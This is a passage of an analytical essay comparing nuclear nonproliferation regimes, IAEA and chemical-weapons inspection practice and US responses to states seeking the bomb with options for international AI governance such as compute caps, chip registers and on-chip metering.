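Each superpower also needs the other's help. If Washington restrained its clients while Moscow armed its own, the United States would be worse off and the Soviet Union better off. Until well into the 1960s, both saw benefits in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. After France became a difficult ally within NATO and China fell out with Moscow, both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were harder to control, and each became willing to restrain its own side. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached the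 understanding in private and to the detriment of particular states. They report that data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply support the model's predictions.

In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that difficult allies caused the change. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States and to Moscow's fear of a nuclear West Germany. On this view, each superpower enforced nonproliferation when nothing else was more urgent. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China.

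Another reviewer in the forum, Julia Macdonald, asks whether a model built for two superpowers can explain a world without them. One answer is that the United States could sustain the regime alone. But a book discussed in a roundtable by Amadae, Miller and colleagues argues that the regime has rested on American leadership and could collapse as that leadership declines. Cooperation has also become harder. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) warns that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the regime. Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts about the American debate, and 40 confirmed that people in their circles often discuss "friendly proliferation", the idea of letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. That idea was marginal ten years earlier, although discussing a policy is far from adopting it.

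### Verdier on the cost of winning states over

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the NPT as a contract in which a nuclear cartel buys other states' restraint. A state's price depends on z, the intensity of its rivalry with a neighbour, and c, the cost of building weapons. If the cartel threatens a sanction d against states that stay out, a state will join and comply only if the reward a satisfies

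a ≥ z − c − d

A bigger sanction for staying out therefore lets the cartel spend less on rewards. But it also brings in states that badly want the bomb and are more tempted to cheat, so the cartel must also threaten a larger penalty for cheating.

Leaving sanctions aside, suppose ten states have prices for restraint of 2, 4, 6, up to 20. The cartel values each state's restraint at 20, and each agreement costs it 5 to negotiate, whether with one state or many. A treaty must offer all its members the same reward, so a treaty with the seven lowest-priced states would cost 7 × 14 + 5, or 103. Seven separate deals would cost 91. The cheapest method is a treaty paying 6 to each of the first three states and individual deals with the next four, which costs 87 in total. The cartel leaves out the last three states because even the eighth would cost 16 + 5, or 21, which is more than its restraint is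 worth.

Verdier finds the same three groups in the nuclear record. Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's terms alone, while South Korea and Taiwan needed American promises and threats. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. To test the model, Verdier examined when 157 countries ratified the treaty. At any given time, a country in an enduring rivalry was 41 percent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one, and a superpower's defence guarantee raised the likelihood by 71 percent. The Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries, had the opposite effect, which Verdier cannot readily explain. These results concern who joined and when, so they are only indirect evidence about who escaped punishment.

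The theories make different predictions about exemptions:

| Account | Who escapes the duty or the penalty | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bull and Simpson | Great powers, openly and in return for special duties | Other states |
| Krasner | Any state whose violation a powerful state prefers to ignore | States without such protection |
| Coe and Vaynman | The superpowers | Their clients as well as their adversaries |
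| Verdier | The nuclear powers; costly holdouts escape the duty but face sanctions | Other members, though some get better terms |

India and Pakistan only partly fit Verdier's account. The model predicts that the cartel will punish the states it excludes, but Verdier records that the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions and the Reagan administration continued military aid to Pakistan. Krasner's theory fits that leniency better.

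### Three possible regimes for AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It considers, as one option, a regime like the NPT, in which a small club keeps the most powerful technology, agrees on norms for using it and compensates everyone else, perhaps with remote access to its models. Great powers would accept this more readily because it protects their lead. It would also need less intrusive monitoring, since tracking chips across borders is easier than checking what a rival does with them. Cheating would matter less, because the tenth state to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power less than the first. But the paper warns that powerful states have reasons to supply their friends and overlook those friends' violations, which could undermine the regime.

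The second option is a set of verified limits that bind the leading states too. Inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for other states to stop it from changing the balance of power. Each leading state would also want to know that it would be no worse off if the agreement collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is not a clear case because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union violated the convention anyway. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned putting nuclear weapons in space, which few thought useful, but did not ban developing them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look practical.

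This pattern should worry anyone who hopes for a binding cap on the leaders, but it rests on only a few cases, and "substitute" is loosely defined. A state that gives up a weapon has to defend itself some other way, so almost any successful ban will seem in hindsight to have involved a technology with a substitute. A stronger test would identify the substitutes before looking at which bans succeeded.

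The third option is an international monopoly, in which only one body develops the most advanced AI. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan. The report argued that inspection among rivals could not provide security, and proposed that an international agency control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. An AI agency might instead control the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would no longer have to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones in national data centres, because no state would have enough chips for a forbidden run. If the agency's lead kept growing, competitors might also stop trying to catch up.

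This is formally the most equal of the three, since every state gives up its own frontier AI development, but inequality could return through control of the agency. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state or group of states could capture it, and expect governments in the Global South to hesitate to trust it. They suggest giving the major powers cryptographic keys, so that no training run could start without their consent, or placing the data centres where any major power could destroy them. Either safeguard would give the major powers something much like a veto.

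### Why a leader might bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argues that a leading state can gain by accepting limits. A state that has just won a major war could dominate the others, but constant coercion takes a lot of resources and its lead will eventually shrink. It can instead offer weaker states institutions that restrain its use of power. They then have less reason to fear domination or abandonment, and they commit themselves to an order that suits the leader and may outlast its superiority. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. A leader can accept such limits and still keep privileges, since the same settlement gave Washington a veto in the Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the International Monetary Fund.

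Whether this works for AI depends on what the leader expects. A government that thinks rivals will overtake it has good reason to lock in limits now, while one that expects a permanent lead has very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the related point that states should favour limits more when they do not know who will win an AI race than when they are confident of winning. Negotiators therefore have a better chance before any state pulls far ahead.

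In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject American self-restraint. They argue that the United States leads in AI, that authoritarian rivals would break any agreement, and that binding limits would help those rivals catch up. A veto would not answer this objection, because they worry about undetected cheating and losing the lead. Reliable verification would address the cheating better than privilege would. If American leaders share this view, offering special rights to leading states may not be enough to make the United States join.

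### Equal limits with unequal votes

Rivals have accepted equal limits on some of their most important weapons. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each and let each side inspect the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once both countries could retaliate after any attack, additional warheads were worth little. The 1987 INF Treaty abolished a class of land-based missiles on both sides, although both kept other nuclear missiles at sea and in the air. These treaties fit the claim about substitutes, but they also show that great powers do not always demand better terms than their main rival. An AI cap would probably be easier to agree on if further increases in capability brought diminishing military returns, but nobody knows whether they will.

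The realist argument also tends to merge two kinds of privilege: control over changes to a treaty's rules and exemption from those rules. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground applied the same ban to every party, but any amendment needed the votes of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (The Spectator, 1963). Those three states could block changes, but the treaty gave them no right to test in the atmosphere. China and France could still complain of a double standard, since the three had built their arsenals by testing freely.

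The Security Council veto goes further. The UN Charter puts the same limits on the permanent members' use of force as on any other state's, but it also lets each of them block sanctions against itself. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. An AI treaty could give leading states a veto over changes to a compute threshold but not over findings of noncompliance or penalties. They could then block new obligations while remaining bound by those they had accepted. Realists would reply that a state able to leave will still refuse to be punished. That is plausible for severe penalties, but less so for a public finding, which harms the violator less and still informs other states.

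### When the danger comes from the leaders

The case for nuclear privilege rested on the assumption that the main danger was the spread of weapons to more states. Existing arsenals were dangerous too, but the superpowers could deter each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that with AI, many of the most severe dangers come from the process of development itself. If two leading states' projects accounted for 90 percent of the risk, a regime that exempted them could directly remove no more than a tenth of it, even if it worked perfectly on everyone else.

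Such a regime might still help indirectly, because fewer competitors could mean less pressure to cut corners on safety. According to the paper, an NPT-style regime could even be sufficient if developers learn to make AI systems safe and then have little reason to build riskier ones. But if developers always consider greater power worth another risk, limiting their number only delays the harm. Exempting the leaders to secure their participation would then defeat the purpose of the agreement.

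Privilege is a poor answer to this problem, but great powers' self-interest might be a better one. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) notes that Bull recognized that great powers can undermine order as well as sustain it, and half of the role he gave them was restraint towards each other. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers restrained their clients only after nuclear-armed allies had caused them trouble. The US and Chinese governments might similarly restrain their own AI companies if they came to see the companies' projects as a danger to themselves and each could check that the other was doing the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would find it easier to limit firms than themselves, but they doubt that firms will remain in charge of the most powerful AI.

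## Who bears inspection under nuclear, chemical and AI verification

If the United States and China restrained their AI companies, each would want to check that the other was doing so, and smaller states in a wider agreement would want the same assurance about both. Past weapons agreements have seldom given every member that assurance. In several of them, the strongest members accept fewer inspections than the rest because the agreement or their own laws allow it.

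### Full coverage and voluntary offers

Non-nuclear-weapon states meet their obligations under Article III of the NPT through comprehensive safeguards agreements, which follow a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agency has both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling submarines, but it must first make an arrangement with the agency and confirm that it will not use the material for weapons.

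The American agreement, in force since 1980, is a voluntary offer. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance, and the agency picks the ones it wants to inspect. The United States can remove a facility from the list at any time, in exceptional circumstances without advance notice, and can withdraw material from a facility under inspection. At the facilities it picks, the agency follows the same procedures as in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The agency's Board can find the United States in noncompliance, but moving material out of safeguards by the agreed procedure would not count as a violation.

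During the NPT negotiations, non-nuclear states argued that inspections would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The United States made its offer to reassure them, and the preamble of the resulting agreement calls for the IAEA to spend no more on it than that purpose requires.

There is a reasonable case for treating the five nuclear-weapon states differently. Inspectors check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, which these states may lawfully make. An inspector who traced American plutonium into a warhead would not have found a breach of the NPT. This reasoning would not apply to an AI limit that bound the leading states, because a forbidden training run in California would then be as much a violation as one in Brazil.

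### Where the inspectors went in 2019

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) gives the inspection effort for each state in person-days (one person-day is one inspector at a facility for up to a day). The five nuclear-weapon states together listed 400 eligible facilities, of which the agency selected 11 and inspected ten. These states received 392 person-days of inspection, about 6 percent of a total of roughly 6,665. Japan received more than three times as many as the five combined.

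| State | Position under the NPT | Sites inspected | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Non-nuclear-weapon state | 104 | 1,318 |
| Iran | Non-nuclear-weapon state | 16 | 1,103 |
| Canada | Non-nuclear-weapon state | 30 | 751 |
| India | Not a member | 13 | 313 |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 3 | 200 |
| Pakistan | Not a member | 9 | 159 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 3 | 110 |
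| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 2 | 67 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 1 | 11 |
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 1 | 4 |
| Israel | Not a member | 2 | 4 |

The difference comes from the choice of facilities, and inspectors do not seem more lenient once they arrive. They spent an average of 96 person-days at each of the three enrichment plants they inspected in nuclear-weapon states, compared with 69 per plant in the largest group of states without nuclear weapons, which includes Japan and Germany. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access, also allows extra visits called complementary accesses. But the agency made none of these in the five nuclear-weapon states, compared with 33 in Iran and 24 in Japan.

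Iran's total partly reflects the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal, and the figure is out of date. According to Newsday, Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable" after attacks and threats against the country, although inspectors had visited most of its undamaged facilities at least once since June 2025.

Robertson (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, used regression on data for 2013 and 2014 to explain the remaining differences in safeguards effort between states. Much of the variation followed the size of a state's safeguarded nuclear industry, almost linearly. Robertson found this surprising, since the number of ways a state could obtain material for a bomb does not rise in simple proportion to the number of its reactors. The result is good evidence that the agency did not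 single out unpopular states. But it is based on the safeguarded industry, and the five nuclear-weapon states decide how much of theirs the agency may consider. An inspectorate can therefore distribute its effort neutrally and still produce an unequal result if some states control what it may see.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The agency restricted distribution of the 2019 figures, but a copy appeared on a law blog. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency does not publish how many inspections it carries out in India, Israel and Pakistan. An AI inspectorate could avoid some suspicion by publishing its visits country by country and its reasons for choosing each site.

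### An equal chemical treaty and an unequal American law

All members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have the same obligations. They must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, which inspectors can begin at 12 hours' notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The inspected state has no right to refuse, though it can shield secrets unrelated to the convention. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

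Congress made the Chemical Weapons Convention less equal when it passed the American implementing law in 1998. Under the US Code's *National security exception* (2019), the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Code also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside US territory. Some American laboratories approved by the OPCW could still analyze the samples, but other governments would have to trust tests that the inspected state ran on its own territory.

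Several other provisions in the US Code give American officials control over inspections. The body that Washington has designated to deal with the OPCW must authorise every inspection. The president may reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court may review that objection. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

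The warrant rule is easier to defend than the rest. The convention lets governments take account of constitutional limits on searches, and American courts apply those limits to everyone. But the convention contains nothing like the president's power to refuse an inspection, so a president who used that power would break the treaty while acting lawfully at home. No president is known to have used it, and the OPCW has routinely inspected American plants. The power may still have done harm, because it weakens any American complaint when another country refuses an inspection. Arms control specialists warned at the time that other members would copy it, and those that did could cite the American law as a precedent.

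In more than 25 years, no member has requested a challenge inspection. Wasil describes how the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations. The American exemption probably explains only a small part of this disuse. A government that requests an inspection may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and its rival may request one in return. The inspected state can also delay entry for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, which may be long enough to remove evidence. Drafters of an AI agreement should not assume that members will use a right to inspect on suspicion just because they all have it.

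### No inspectors for anyone, or the same number for both sides

The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same ban to all its members but has no inspection system. Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a small laboratory can use much the same equipment to make medicines or weapons. Some other governments also had reservations, but American opposition ended the negotiations.

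The result is formally equal, because no state has to admit inspectors. In practice it favours states with good intelligence services, which can watch others without being watched. A weaker state has few ways to check its suspicions about a neighbour. An AI agreement would have the same problem if the leading AI states refused all inspection.

New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, subjected both countries to the same inspections. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 short-notice inspections a year on the other's territory. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for sites with only non-deployed systems. Each government chose which of the other's declared bases to visit. Neither could expect access to the other's bases if it kept its own off the list, so both had a practical reason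 to admit inspectors.

The arrangement worked for about nine years. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to resume them in 2022, Moscow refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States and gave the Americans an advantage. American officials denied this. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's complaint may have been a pretext, but it shows that equal inspection quotas are equal in practice only if both sides' inspectors can get visas and flights.

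A quota of this sort would suit an agreement between the United States and China, because each has many large data centres that the other would like to inspect. It would do little for a country such as Kenya. An equal right to inspect helps a state with little computing power only if its own inspectors, or those of an agency it trusts, can visit data centres in the leading AI states. If those states refuse, it has almost no data centres of its own to close to their inspectors in return.

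### How AI hardware could report on its users

Much of the interest in AI verification concerns chips, because monitoring them might reduce the number of buildings inspectors need to enter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a worldwide register of advanced chips, identity checks on buyers, checks on a chip's location after sale, and hardware that could shut down a large cluster when it exceeded an agreed limit.

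*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms of this kind and how close each is to working. Some rely on existing records, such as cloud companies' billing data on how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. In cooperative settings, software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

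On-chip metering is more ambitious. In one design, the manufacturer adds thousands of security blocks to each chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence, a message signed with a secret cryptographic key. The block checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer has stored permanently in the chip, and without a valid licence it switches off essential circuits. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

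Whoever holds the secret key can therefore decide whether the chip keeps running. If an American company or agency held it, Washington could stop a data centre in India by declining to renew a licence, but India could do nothing similar in return. Reporting would be unequal too, as long as the usage data went first to the manufacturer or its home government. Without an agreement to share control, the work would probably fall to the parties that already do something close to it:

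| Task | Who would probably do it | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build the meter | Chip designers and manufacturers | Leave it out of chips for favoured customers |
| Sign the licences | The designer or its home government | Stop computers in other countries |
| Keep the register | Chip sellers and export officials | Track foreign buyers more closely than domestic ones |
| Read the usage data | Cloud companies and their regulators | Learn what foreign customers are training |

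Importing states would be visible at nearly every stage. Their chips would enter the register at sale, cross a border and then report their location. A producing state could keep a batch of chips for its military off the register, or have them made without the meter. Producers would still be partly visible, since American companies design most advanced chips but rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. But Taiwan depends on American protection, so it would find it hard to expose a secret American order. China is developing its own production and could also keep some of it outside the system.

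Timing could also favour states that already have large stocks of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering needs 18 months to four years of development, then four years for wide enough deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. If the duty applied only to new chips, these states would keep unmetered computing power, much as the NPT's cut-off date favoured states that had already tested a bomb. The advantage would shrink as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

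Joint control could remove some of these inequalities. Inspectors could count chips at the factory, before anyone decided where to send them. They could also open a random sample, including chips meant for the producing state's own use, to confirm that the meters were present. Ansari argues that hardware need only reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, not prevent it.

Engineers could also split the signing key among several governments. If every government had to sign, each would hold a veto, as the major powers would with Emery-Xu and colleagues' keys. If one signature were enough, each leading state could license itself. Requiring, say, four of seven signatures would avoid both problems, though a bloc of four could still favour its allies.

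### Would the burden fall mostly on the leaders?

An AI inspectorate may not concentrate on weaker states, because they have so little to inspect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. If inspectors distributed visits in proportion to computing power, about 90 percent would go to these two countries. Nuclear safeguards have the opposite pattern, partly because the states with the most weapons could exclude their facilities.

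This argument is strong if the leaders open all their data centres. Suppose instead that each withheld four-fifths of its computing power from inspection on national security grounds. The same rule would then distribute visits across 15 units of American computing power, three of Chinese and ten in the rest of the world. Other countries would receive 36 percent of the inspections while holding 10 percent of the total computing power.

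Who bears inspection also depends on the unit that inspectors count. Gomes reports a survey of public cloud regions, the areas in which a company groups its data centres. China and the United States together had 49 regions with the chips used for AI, and other countries had 52. An agency that visited every region equally often would make about half its visits outside the two leading states. Allocating visits by computing power would put more of the burden on those two states, and would better match the risk if the main danger came from the largest training runs.

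Site visits are also only part of the burden. A company in Nairobi that rents chips in Virginia would appear in an American cloud provider's records even if no inspector went to Kenya. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours safeguards in hardware but wants them under a multilateral body like the IAEA, and warns that restrictions on access would deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure. The United States and China would still have the most control over everyone else if they received most of the visits but also held the keys and read the data.

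## United States responses to allies and adversaries that sought the bomb

Governments decide how to respond to what inspectors find. For most of the nuclear age, the United States has had more power than any other government to punish states that sought the bomb, because it could withhold aid, arms, reactor fuel or military protection. Declassified American records show what officials knew about several of these states at the time, so historians can examine whether Washington was lenient out of ignorance or by choice.

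### Israel

Israel began building a nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes an American intelligence report of 2 December 1960 that said the project included a plutonium separation plant, a sign that Israel wanted weapons. Later estimates left this out, and nobody has explained why. President Kennedy pressed hard for access. According to the National Security Archive, he warned Israel's leaders in 1963 that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona.

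American scientists visited Israel's nuclear site at Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969, depending on the count, but had little freedom to look around. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) records that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol allowed the 1965 team one day instead of two and rejected the guidelines that Washington had proposed. Staff spent weeks disguising the site before each visit. Israel finished an underground separation plant by 1965, began producing plutonium in 1966 and assembled its first devices just before the war of June 1967. Much of the American leniency until then came from ignorance, and as late as April 1967 a visiting team reported that no separation plant existed.

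By late 1968, American officials knew much more about Israel's nuclear program. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, tried to make the sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought that only a test or a public announcement would count as introducing them, while Warnke thought that having all the parts would. President Johnson told Warnke to drop the demand, and the sale went ahead with each government keeping its own definition.

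The Nixon administration reopened the question of Israel's nuclear program in 1969. Burr and Cohen (2014) found that the State Department and the Pentagon both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and stop its weapons work, but State wanted to begin with persuasion and the Pentagon with pressure. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy", but Nixon refused to withhold the Phantom jets. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon and that the White House then stopped pressing her. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the lower-level officials who were still trying to arrange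 one.

No American law required Nixon to do otherwise. Congress did not pass a law cutting off aid over enrichment until 1976, and Israel was not bound by the NPT. Nixon had also told officials not to press any country to sign the treaty. But American officials were careful about what they put on record. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted a private Israeli assurance that he could cite as a reason for relaxing the pressure. In 1975 the State Department declined to tell Congress that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies believed it did. An administration that avoids making such a finding does not need a waiver to suspend the penalties that the finding would trigger.

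### Pakistan

Pakistan had not joined the NPT either, but American law did require a penalty in its case. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries outside the treaty that started enriching uranium for weapons. In 1978 American officials discovered that Pakistan was buying parts for a centrifuge plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes how the Carter administration tried diplomatic pressure and then cut off aid in April 1979, even though State Department officials valued Pakistan as a moderate state in an unstable region.

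Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for aid to the Afghan resistance. Within two weeks Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period lists getting around the Symington Amendment as one of the administration's aims. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in aid, which its military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress agreed on a five-year waiver of the amendment.

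The Reagan administration knew early on that Pakistan was working toward a bomb. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* cites State Department analysts who judged in June 1981 that Pakistan could probably make a workable device, although it would lack the material for a test until about 1983. In December 1982, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. When an American envoy confronted Zia in 1987 with intelligence that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent, far beyond the 5 percent limit he had accepted, Zia laughed and said the Americans would have to take his word.

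The White House also helped to weaken the law. In 1985 Senator John Glenn wanted to make aid conditional on the president certifying that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. Congress instead passed the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year only that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its acquiring one. The president could therefore certify this even while Pakistan was making all the parts for a device.

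Another 1985 law, the Solarz Amendment, cut off aid to governments that illegally bought material in the United States for a bomb. In July 1987 customs officials arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national, for trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) shows that the head of the government's arms control agency argued for cutting aid, while the State Department resisted because talks on Afghanistan were at a critical stage. On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and other charges. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. In January 1988 he accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied and waived it.

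Bush (1989), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, again certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device that October, about eight months after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The following March, Bush (1990), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, waived the penalty for enrichment for another year. In October 1990 he could no longer make the certification, and aid and arms sales stopped (Congressional Research Service, 2001). This was probably mostly because Pakistan had lost its value as an ally, but the 1989 certification doesn't fully fit that explanation because it came after the Soviet withdrawal, and Pakistan's programme had also advanced in the meantime.

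### India

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 surprised the US government. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), US intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of a test. India had taken the plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and described the test as a peaceful explosion. In a telegram the next day, Kissinger (1974) called it "highly unwise" to organise a worldwide reaction, because this would antagonise India for no benefit and do little to stop other countries.

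India had not violated the NPT, and no American law then prescribed a penalty. The National Security Archive notes that India still lost much of the foreign technical help its civilian programme had relied on. The main exporting countries also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later required buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

President George W. Bush reversed this policy in July 2005, when he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear trade. Congress changed American law to allow this trade in 2006, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its safeguards condition after heavy American lobbying. India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, but not the other eight or its weapons.

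Bush got the rule changed openly for India, whereas Reagan had overlooked a violation by Pakistan. Franck would have asked whether the exception followed a general principle. Its defenders said India qualified because it had not spread its technology, while the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge designs to several countries. But the suppliers exempted India by name and set no criteria that another state could try to meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. American officials also wanted India as a partner against China, so the principle seems at least partly a justification for a decision they had made for other reasons.

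### Allies that Washington stopped

The United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea not to build nuclear weapons, so it did not simply spare its friends. Both allies had joined the NPT. In December 1975 American intelligence estimated that Taiwan and Pakistan could each have a nuclear device as early as 1978, and South Korea by 1979.

South Korea was planning to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for its power reactors and the wider security relationship, and Seoul cancelled it in early 1976. That same year, Taiwan promised not to extract plutonium, but its scientists kept trying. In 1988 one of them took evidence to the CIA, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but some of its leaders wanted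 to keep other options open. Successive American administrations pressed it to join the NPT, and it signed in November 1969, two months after Nixon met Meir.

These countries relied on American troops or weapons against a much stronger neighbour, and the United States was prepared to use that dependence as leverage. Israel also relied on American Phantom jets, though less completely, but in 1969 Nixon decided not to use them as leverage. Israel's case therefore differed partly because the United States was less willing to apply pressure.

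### Inhibition, bargains and unseen threats

Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a driving aim of American policy, separate from containing the Soviet Union. He uses "inhibition" to mean efforts to slow, halt or reverse other states' programmes, and to limit the damage when those efforts failed. Gavin holds that Washington used tools including treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive attack on "friend and foe alike". The cases of Taiwan and South Korea support his argument.

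In the Maddux and Macdonald review forum, Julia Macdonald argues that it is hard to say which policies would count against Gavin's theory when its list of tools includes alliances, civil nuclear cooperation and even stationing American nuclear weapons abroad. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, accepts the general pattern but thinks Gavin pays too little attention to the exceptions.

*Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) examines those exceptions, covering Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Rabinowitz and Miller find that the United States did try to stop all three, though many accounts suggest it did little, and that when it failed it tried to prevent testing and other further steps. On this view, the Nixon–Meir understanding was less unusual than it seems. Rabinowitz's research, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, treats it as the first of three Cold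 War deals on nuclear tests; the other two were with Pakistan and South Africa.

These bargains had some value. An undeclared bomb puts less pressure on neighbours to build their own, and Pakistan did not test until 1998. But they set a much easier standard than the one applied to South Korea, which could not even buy a plutonium extraction plant. Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further against these states had they mattered less to it, for example by making the Phantom sale depend on the NPT. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, thinks Brown's remark about setting the issue aside counts against the claim that opposition to Pakistan's programme never fully receded.

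The record of sanctions the United States has imposed may understate how well the threat of sanctions works. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat deters mainly states that depend on the United States, and does so before they start a weapons programme. The laws of the late 1970s made that threat more credible. States that went ahead anyway were mostly those with little to lose from American penalties, so the sanctions that Washington imposed usually failed.

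Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 12 of them depend on American aid, fuel or protection. If the threat of losing that support deters 11 of the 12, one dependent state and the eight independent ones will face sanctions. An observer who counted only the penalties would conclude that the United States punishes its adversaries and spares its friends, although most of the friends had backed down under American pressure. If Washington enforced an AI limit by controlling chip sales, the record of penalties could be just as misleading, because countries that relied on American chips might comply without being penalised.

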